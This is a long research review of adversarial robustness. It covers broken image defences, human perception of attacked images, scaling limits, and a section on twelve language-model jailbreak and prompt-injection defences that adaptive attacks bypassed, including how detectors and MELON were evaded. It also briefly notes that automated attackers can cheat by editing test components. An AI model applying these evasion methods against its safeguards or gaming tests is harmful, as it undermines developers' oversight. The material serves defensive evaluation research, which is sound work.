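In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that the defence denies the attacker a useful slope without removing the adversarial examples. This can happen in several ways:

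- A step such as rounding has no usable slope.
- The defence makes random choices, so the slope is different each time.
- A long chain of computations makes the slope vanish or explode.

Some defences stop standard attacks only by obscuring the gradients those attacks follow, for instance by making random choices each time the model runs. An attacker who knows this can usually get around it, in that case by averaging over the random choices. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in 2018 and found this problem in seven, of which they broke six completely and one partially. They did not find it in Mądry's adversarial training, which was also among the nine.

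"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" suggests some quick checks for obfuscated gradients. One is to let the attack change the image by any amount. It should then succeed every time, since it could replace the image entirely. If it doesn't, the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to robustness.

By 2020 many researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences that had been tested this way, all from leading conferences, and got past every one. The original attacks had not been adapted closely enough to the defences. No single method worked on all thirteen, so a defender can't meet this standard by following a checklist or running a package like AutoAttack.

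Carlini and colleagues had already explained why defenders are poorly placed to do this work. After spending months trying to make a defence succeed, they have to switch their frame of mind completely and try as hard as possible to make it fail. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that researchers were still publishing defences that "are broken by undergrads". He also thought the field had become very good at evaluating defences correctly, at least when people tried hard.

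### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models then repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, or prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs run with little computing power.

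Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and chose for each defence the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. The attackers included search programs, programs trained by trial and error, and people. The success rates below are the shares of test cases in which the attackers achieved their goal.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
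|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Extra markers, or a repeat of the user's request | Over 95% for both |
| RPO | A protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | A separate detector | Over 90% for each |
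| PIGuard | A separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test phrase that an injection should disrupt | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | A second run with a different request, to expose injected actions | 95% |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, a test bed of everyday tasks for AI agents, their reported success rate was 2% against MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The figures in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each inventor's own test procedure. They checked every successful attack by hand, since the programs that grade attacks can be fooled too.

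Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. Attacks that used repeated search without any knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76% of cases, and full knowledge of the defence raised this to 95%. An evaluation that stopped at repeated search would have found MELON weak but still overstated its protection.

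People did even better than programs. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded every time on a subset of the scenarios, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage because it pools the efforts of a crowd. With images, however, a short program finds adversarial examples far more reliably than any person could. No automated attack on language models is as dependable as AutoAttack is on image classifiers, so surviving every automated attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a chatbot than for an image classifier.

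*AutoPI* (2026) cites a separate study in which white-box adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight agent defences tested. A broken defence may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having as one layer among several because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A claimed break can also be wrong. The best recent example began in August 2024, when *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced an image defence that needed no adversarial training. At the usual budget of 8/255, it reported accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%. All but the 72% are higher than the current RobustBench leaders' figures.

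The defence makes copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4, adds noise and small random shifts, and feeds them to the network together. It reads predictions from the network's intermediate layers as well as its last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the last layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly indicate a dog.

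A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions and limits the influence of any one layer. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for a class is the *k*-th highest of its resulting scores, so an attacker gains little by fooling one layer very thoroughly.

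Fort and Lakshminarayanan also gave visual evidence. Changes that fool an ordinary network tend to look like noise, but changes designed to fool this model looked to people like the wrong class. They hypothesised that a model with this property will also be robust.

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues replied in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust and that its scores came from gradient masking, the broader name for defences that hide the slope. This is plausible given how CrossMax works. The layer that supplies the *k*-th highest score keeps changing as the attack proceeds, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented as an advantage. This hinders real attackers, but also any test that relies on following a slope, and the random noise adds to the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues reported that accuracy fell almost to zero under an attack that took this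 into account.

Their code contained a serious error, which *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes in detail. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change a pixel by at most 8/255. That limit should have applied to the total change from the original image, but the code measured it from the previous round's altered image. The total change had reached about 30.5/255 by the fourth round and could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds, which is more than half of the pixel range and enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey square.

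The first result did not refute the defence, because it broke the rule that an attack has to respect the defender's threat model. Fort found the error by reading the attackers' private code. The first author confirmed it by e-mail on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later.

In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues thank Fort and report less dramatic results. The attack, now within the budget, lowers accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the version they attacked does much worse than Mądry's seven-year-old network.

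Fort objects that the attack targeted a quick demonstration model. He tried his own adaptive attack on a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a larger network, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count because they fool people too. At a lecture, he showed an altered image of a house that the model classified as a road, and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the model. But Fort chose the two images himself, so they can't show how common such cases are.

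The claim of record-breaking robustness has failed for the version that outsiders could test. They could not test the strongest models because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Fort calls those models' robustness "non-trivial", a much weaker claim than the original, and his figure of more than 20% is only an upper bound from one attack. The method may give some real robustness without adversarial training, which would still be interesting.

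Attacks on language models can go wrong in a similar way, so a claimed break needs checking as much as a claimed defence does. *GPT-Red* (2026) warns that an automated attacker may cheat by editing parts of a test that a realistic adversary couldn't reach. *GreyZone* (2026) argues that anyone evaluating an automated attack service has to define success explicitly and say what evidence supports it.

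### What "tested against thousands of attacks" is worth

Developers often harden their agents by using a program to search for prompt injections that work, then retraining the agents on them. The number of attacks found this way is a poor guide to how strong the resulting defence is.

He and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, compared two such programs on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Across 560 practice tasks, PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing the user's task without following the injection. They then tested both copies with three attacks unseen in training and took the worst result for each copy. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 47.5% of the test tasks, compared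 with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a simpler training method that copies recorded good behaviour. They also added their own attack program, PIPETTE-Red. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks were hijacked under the worst of the three attacks.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
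|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models but gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. Two of those three differences were only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 11 and 19 isn't conclusive, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten under a standard test that treats the two results as independent. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model.

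The number of attacks a method finds is a weak guide to how strong the resulting defence will be. More attacks do not necessarily make a defence worse. PIPETTE-Red found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and produced the strongest defence in every setting.

He and colleagues suspect that the older programs kept repeating themselves. Once a program finds a technique that works, it earns the same reward for using it again, so it produces thousands of variations. Both programs include a check meant to force variety, but RL-Hammer's inventors found that their program could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE-Red therefore gives the attacker an extra reward for new techniques:

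$$r=s\,(1-E)$$

Here *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. *E* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how completely previously found techniques explain the new attack, so a reworded copy of an old attack gets almost no credit.

The same kind of score supports their explanation. On Qwen3-4B, the score for how well RL-Hammer's collection of techniques explained a set of unseen attacks levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a language model does the grading and nobody has checked its grades against human judgement. He and colleagues also don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause of the difference.

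The complete PIPETTE system, which adds a new training method, did well against two search programs that could make about 250 attempts per task. On GPT-OSS-20B, the more successful program hijacked 37 of the 40 tasks before the training and 4 afterwards. But neither program received instructions specific to PIPETTE, so these tests were adaptive only in that the programs searched repeatedly. Both relied on a small attacking model, and He and colleagues concede that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often.

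MetaSecAlign is a reason to take that concession seriously. In He's study, one of the same search programs hijacked only 12.5% of tasks against it, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with their own search attack. The settings differ, and even the undefended Llama model in He's study was hijacked on only 17.5% of tasks, but a low hijacking rate under a weak attack clearly doesn't guarantee a low rate under a stronger one.

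Even a perfect score on thousands of attacks limits the likely success rate only for the collection they were drawn from. If 7,132 independently drawn attacks all failed, a statistician could be 95% confident that this rate is below about 0.04%, but a real attacker can use attacks from outside the collection. Help Net Security suggests asking a vendor how many distinct techniques the tests covered, how well the agent resisted an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job.

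### What would justify confidence

The most basic requirement is that other people can examine the defence. In the dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere", Zhang and colleagues could attack the defence because a demonstration was public, and Fort could find their error because he saw their code. The argument over the stronger models remains open because those models weren't available. For PIPETTE, He and colleagues promise to release the code on publication. For language models, Nasr and colleagues also want defenders to make the system easy to query and to give human attackers the details of every defence in it.

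The attackers should be independent and skilled. All thirteen defences in Tramèr's study failed, even though their inventors had already tried to break them. Skilled attackers are scarce, and the same few people keep appearing. Carlini, for example, co-wrote the studies that re-examined defensive distillation, the nine defences from 2018, the thirteen from 2020, "Ensemble everything everywhere" and the twelve language-model defences. Many defences have probably never faced an attacker that skilled.

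The time a defence has survived is evidence of robustness only if people have been trying to break it. The accuracy of Mądry's network under attack has fallen by less than two percentage points since 2017, which is impressive because so many researchers have attacked it. An obscure defence may stay unbroken for just as long because nobody attacks it. Academic researchers have an incentive to test prominent claims, and they publish what they find. Someone who attacks a deployed system for profit has a stronger incentive to succeed and good reason to keep it secret, so a company that knows of no successful attacks may have failed to notice one.

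### Absence of attacks and absence of evidence

A sceptic can object that surviving past attacks proves nothing, since the next one may succeed. Carlini and colleagues agree and call robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

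This is correct, but it doesn't make all unbroken defences equally doubtful. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a defence is breakable, and *q* the chance that the test would find a break if one exists. If the defence survives, the probability that it is breakable anyway is:

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)}$$

In the re-examinations of nine, thirteen and twelve defences, attackers at least partly broke 32 of the 34, which suggests a high value for *p*. They may have picked some of the easier targets, so this example uses *p* = 0.9. If the test is a fixed list of old attacks with a 20% chance of finding a break, surviving it lowers the probability only to 88%. Surviving a search program that finds 69% of breaks, roughly the rate in Nasr's comparison with people, lowers it to 74%. Surviving an excellent team that finds 90% of breaks lowers it to 47%.

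On these assumptions, a new defence that survives a first-rate attack still has about an even chance of being breakable. Getting that probability below 10% would take a test that finds about 99% of breaks, and nobody knows how to verify that a test is that good. Independent teams can reach that rate together if they try different ideas, since two teams that each miss 10% of breaks would jointly miss 1%. If they overlook the same attacks, the second team adds very little. A mathematical proof avoids this difficulty because it covers attacks that nobody has tried, though only within the threat model it assumes.

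## Solved as matching human accuracy under attack

People recognise most adversarial images easily, so human accuracy is a natural target for models. A model meets this standard when it makes no more errors than people do on the same attacked images.

### The argument from human vision

The usual argument is that small designed changes don't fool people, so robust classification must be possible, and a good enough machine should score close to 100%. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call this kind of reasoning an "existence proof". Before machines could recognise objects, researchers similarly inferred that it should be possible because brains can do it. Elsayed and colleagues add that if adversarial examples do fool the brain, researchers should perhaps stop trying to build robust models and instead design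 systems that stay secure when a model inside them fails.

It is reasonable to infer from human brains that a machine could match human accuracy under attack, but this doesn't show that current networks can do so or what it would require. Elsayed and colleagues note that the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones, while the networks they studied pass signals only forward.

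The target of 100% also requires every attacked image to still match its original label, and some of AutoAttack's images may not.

### What happens when people see adversarial images

Researchers can't attack a person the way they attack a network, because they can't read the brain's parameters and calculate which changes to an image would mislead it. Instead, they design images to fool networks and test whether the same images fool people.

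Elsayed and colleagues designed their adversarial images to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. The attack could change each colour value by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

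People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on clean ones. To check whether the changes had just spoiled the pictures, Elsayed and colleagues also flipped each change upside down before adding it to its image. The flipped changes were just as large but hardly affected the networks, and they affected people less too. Of the 35 participants who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate under the real attack than under the flipped one. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the same number of participants in each group as in this one, probably using the same data. They estimate that the real attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the flipped one did.

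With no time limit, people mostly recognised the right object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may be more robust when the brain's feedback connections have time to work, or that they may be just as vulnerable to other images that attacks on forward-only networks don't find.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. In one experiment, people saw two altered copies of the same picture and had to choose the one that looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. The attack had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. With changes of 2 steps, people chose the copy pushed towards "cat" in 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that the attack had not targeted chose it in 85.3%.

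The study had almost 400 participants, so this small effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it hardly matters for accuracy. When people classified single altered images, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

Results from experiments that offer people a short list of answers also need careful interpretation. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often tell which label a machine will give an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement between people and machines is weak. It fell almost to chance when they controlled for which images were used, which answers were offered and other details. People can also guess a machine's label without being fooled by the image themselves.

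The strongest evidence against human robustness comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They designed images against adversarially trained networks. Their 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. The ℓ2 budget was 30, and random changes of that size don't stop people from recognising an object.

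At this budget, the designed changes made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Images designed against an ordinary network had almost no effect. The results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so haste is probably not the main explanation, although 800 milliseconds is still brief.

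The budget was much larger than those on the leaderboards. Gaziv's images contain 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ2 distance of 30 typically changes each value by about 20 steps out of 255. Changing every value by the full 8 steps would give an ℓ2 distance of only about 12. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people fail at the usual budgets. People were also more robust than the adversarially trained networks, since disrupting people to the same degree took about twice as much change.

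People seemed almost immune to small changes to images until researchers used better networks to design the changes. Measured human accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, as it is for a network.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Networks might reach human accuracy if developers simply made them larger and trained them on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% in 2024, estimated how far this would go. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results:

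$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*L* is the test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images and is lower for better networks. *N* is the number of parameters in the network, and *D* is the number of training images. The other letters are constants. For synthetic images as good as real ones, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and *E* = 0.48.

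The two fractions shrink slowly as the network and its training set grow. Halving *A/N^α* takes a network about 18 times larger, and halving *B/D^β* takes about 20 times as many images. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that a straight line converts loss into accuracy under attack:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

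With *L* = 0.48, the accuracy is 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%. Lower-quality synthetic images raise *E*. For one of the best image generators used, *E* is about 0.56, which lowers the plateau to about 84%.

Approaching the ceiling would take an enormous amount of computation. Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training, mainly because every image must be attacked before the network learns from it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the total number of arithmetic operations as 7,822 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of image samples used in training. Their record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, so it needed about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Even with 7,000 times as many operations, the predicted accuracy is only about 80% if the images come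 from the same generator.

They estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about 700 million times as many as the record network used. That would occupy 25,000 leading AI chips for about 3,000 years, even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. However, the fitted curve levels off at 89.8%, slightly below their human estimate of 90.46%, so it never reaches human accuracy. At 10³⁰ operations it gives about 89%.

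The formula seems useful for choosing the size of a network. According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the computing power used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues then used the same computing power to train a network less than a third as large, which scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old one.

The ceiling is much less certain because it lies far outside the range of their results. The record network's accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.7 on the straight line, well above 0.48. The line also can't hold everywhere, since it gives an accuracy above 100% for any loss below 0.34. Another formula they fitted has *E* = 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. All these estimates assume one family of networks and one style of training, so a better method might have a higher ceiling.

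### The images that the record network got wrong

A ceiling below 100% could mean that this kind of training can't do better, or that some attacked images no longer have a correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated the second possibility by looking at the images.

Their network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these images at their own pace, then the originals. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the altered versions as a fourth rater.

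On average, the three people got about 64% of the altered images right, and GPT-4 got 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would also recognise all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly. This gives an overall human accuracy of 90.46%.

Perhaps a third of people's errors on the altered images would have happened without the attack. People did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals, which implies that they got more than a tenth of the originals wrong.

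Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. They chose this rule to avoid counting too many lucky guesses. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer showed what they were labeled as.

About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning that most participants made the same wrong choice as the network. The attack had given some of these images features of birds, deer or dogs that weren't in the originals. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object. The attack used a budget of 8/255, which researchers often describe as imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that used an image with changes of 8/255 as its example of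 a "highly perturbed" picture.

Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273, and the network classified 7,371 of these correctly. The last two rows of the table follow from the accuracies Bartoldson and colleagues report.

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |
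| Network errors for each human error | 2.8 | 5.8 |

The network falls short of human accuracy whether or not the invalid images are counted. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that networks are closer to human performance than researchers had thought. This is true if researchers had been assuming a human score of 100%, because the network is about 17 points behind people rather than 26. But removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points, so the gap stays the same, and the network looks worse when measured by the ratio of its errors to people's.

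The rise in the human score is also partly circular. The raters' answers determined which images to remove, so the remaining images were bound to be easier for people. On the 727 invalid images, the average person was right only about 14% of the time, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing.

### Human errors and invalid images

An altered image that fools everyone can be treated as a human error, if the original label still applies, or as an invalid test if it doesn't. Human accuracy is around 90% when such images count as errors. Gaziv and colleagues describe these images as disrupting human perception, while Bartoldson and colleagues call them invalid.

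An altered image is no longer a photograph of a real scene, so its correct label is hard to determine. Elsayed and colleagues recognised this problem in 2018. They could identify errors by their hurried participants, because people with unlimited time still saw the original class. This approach can't measure the accuracy of people with unlimited time, because they automatically score 100% if their own judgement defines the correct answer.

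Some researchers exclude invalid images by definition, much as Suggala and colleagues did in 2019. Two later examples are *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) and *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025). Both 2025 definitions need a rule that gives the true label of every altered input. Nobody has such a rule for photographs, so researchers have to ask people to label them.

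Removing test images after an attack only roughly approximates these definitions. If AutoAttack makes a horse unrecognisable, a different change within the same budget might leave it recognisable and still fool the network. Deleting the image would hide that failure. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore also want new attacks that produce only valid images. Such an attack would fool their network at least 1,902 times, once for each valid image they found. The network's accuracy against valid changes is thus at most 80.98% of all 10,000 test images, and a better attack could lower that figure.

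### Whether the comparison is fair

The comparison strongly favours people because the raters saw images that AutoAttack had designed to fool the network rather than humans. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their human figures show how often the correct class is still visible, not how well people would perform if attacked directly.

Accuracy can depend heavily on whether the images were designed to fool the particular system being tested. For example, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network did much better on images designed against a separately trained copy than on images designed against the network itself. People might also do much worse on images designed specifically to fool them. A model that made no more errors than people on images designed to fool the model would therefore have passed a harder test than the people did.

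The assumption about the other 7,371 images favours people too. If they misread 2% of those images, their estimated accuracy would fall from 90.46% to about 89%. The human standard also depends on whether it measures an individual or a group. If every image that passed the validity rule counted as a success for the raters as a group, their accuracy would be 92.73%, although GPT-4 contributed to that result.

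The pass mark can also change with the model. People have little trouble with images designed against an ordinary network but find those designed against a robust network harder, so the human score may fall as models improve. The fall may not be steady, since images designed against Gaziv's network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 10 misled people less than those designed against the one trained with a budget of 3. Researchers would need new human ratings for each model because different images may be invalid for each.

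Three raters from the same research team are too few to settle how well people perform. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence, but nobody seems to have repeated the full study with independent raters.

More recent studies have measured people on different tasks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs overlaid with geometric patterns into ten classes. With no time limit, they averaged over 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, though each level had only 25 images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) collected 10,080 judgements from 60 people. The images were computer-generated and designed to make robust models disagree, so the study tests whether models and people draw the same boundaries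 between categories, not how well people resist small changes to photographs.

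## Solved as agreeing with human judgement on any input

A model can match human accuracy and still disagree with people about many images. Suppose a model and a person each label 90 of 100 images correctly. They disagree about 20 images if their errors fall on entirely different ones, though they may agree about all 100 if they get the same ten wrong.

A high score also doesn't show which features the model uses. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners mostly photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network that had learned to recognise the camera would do very well on such photographs, but it might classify a wolf photographed with a phone as a pet.

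Under a stricter standard, a model is robust only if it agrees with people on every input that people classify clearly. This includes inputs that are far from any test image or don't resemble a photograph.

### A definition without a distance limit

Ma and Ying (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher*, state this standard formally. They call the labeller, usually a person, the teacher *T*, and the model the student *S*. The teacher can also answer "uncertain". The student is strongly robust if

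$$S(x)=T(x)\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ on which } T \text{ is certain.}$$

Robust accuracy is measured only on images within a set perturbation budget of the test images, and it counts only the original label as correct, even if the perturbation has changed what the image shows. Under Ma and Ying's definition, the correct label would also change.

Their simplest example shows how a model can pass one test and fail the other. Each input is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The teacher looks only at the first number and assigns class A if it is 0.5 or more and class B if it is −0.5 or less. Anything in between is unclear. In the training data, both numbers are always at least 0.5 or both are at most −0.5. A model might learn to add the two numbers and check whether the sum is positive. It labels all the training data correctly, and no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.7 can alter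 any of those answers. But it puts (0.6, −0.9) in class B, while the teacher is certain it belongs in A.

The model could not have learned from the training data which number mattered. Ma and Ying therefore think the teacher has to explain how it decides. They prove that in some cases a model that can only query more labels won't learn enough in a reasonable time.

The definition requires nothing where the teacher is uncertain, so a model that confidently classifies random static as a 7 doesn't violate it. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, suggests that a model shouldn't be confident about an image when the labeller isn't, which would cover such cases.

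### When the picture changes and the answer doesn't

A typical adversarial attack makes a model change its answer when it shouldn't, but a model can also fail to change its answer when it should. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study this second kind of error, called excessive invariance, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and some robust models still label it 3. Someone could exploit such errors to turn a harmless picture into a forbidden one that a content filter still labels harmless.

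For a classifier *f*, a correctly labelled image *x* and a budget ε, an altered image *x′* produces an invariance error if

$$f(x')=f(x),\qquad O(x')\neq O(x),\qquad D(x,x')\le\varepsilon.$$

Here *O* is the label people give, and *D* is the distance. The altered image also has to show some recognisable class, so corrupting it beyond recognition doesn't count.

Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST digits. For each digit, their program searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of people gave the digit the same new label.

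With each pixel changed by up to 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, the program succeeded on 21 of 100 digits and the hand-made changes succeeded on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 digits and the hand-made changes on 88%. The assumption that a digit keeps its label within the budget is therefore false for many digits even at 0.3.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked which models also gave the new label to the images that people now labelled differently. ABS and Binary-ABS are the MNIST models that Schott and colleagues introduced in 2018.

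| Model | Agreement with people, changes up to 0.3 | Agreement with people, changes up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |
| Mądry's network, trained at ε = 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one, which itself did badly. The percentages in the first column rest on few images, since people changed their answer on only about a fifth of the digits at that budget. Scores are higher at 0.4 because a larger change to the image is more likely to change the model's answer too. The last figure isn't a fair test of Mądry's network, which was never meant to withstand changes above 0.3.

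### Why a larger budget can make this worse

Every image has a smallest change that would turn it into a clear example of another class. If training allows changes larger than that, the robust-accuracy formula still counts only the old label as correct, so training rewards the model for giving the wrong answer. If training allows only smaller changes, the model may still be fooled by larger ones that a person would ignore.

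A single budget often can't avoid both problems, because a change that preserves an input's meaning can be larger than one that alters it. In Goodfellow's example, the noisy 4 is further from the original in ℓ2 distance than a real 9 is.

A better distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. Such a distance would make it possible to classify every image correctly with only one labelled example per class, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Finding it is therefore as hard as solving the original problem.

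They also tested the effect of the budget by training networks against ℓ∞ changes of different maximum sizes, up to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets had higher robust accuracy but agreed less often with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. A network trained at 0.2 gained little protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3, but was more prone to invariance errors at that size than an undefended network.

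A proof of robustness doesn't ensure agreement with human judgement, because it guarantees only that the network will keep giving the original label. One network has a correct proof of at least 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, including those where the changes didn't affect anyone's judgement, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

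The same reasoning applies to the MNIST model whose developers proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. The proof covers all but 6.68% of the test digits, and people read 21 of 100 altered digits as something else. If those 100 digits are typical, the model must misread an altered version of at least 14% of digits. This seriously weakens the case for calling MNIST nearly solved, and Tramèr and colleagues say it is far from solved.

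Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain how a network can become this insensitive without losing accuracy on ordinary digits. The true class depends on one number, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, either 1 or −1, has almost nothing to do with the class in general, but in the curated dataset the two numbers nearly always have the same sign. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on the dataset and withstands changes of up to 0.99, even though a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the true class. MNIST seems to contain similar clues. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in that dataset, and changes of 0.4 don't affect it much.

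If that explanation is right, more varied training data should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker could also rotate and shift slightly. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

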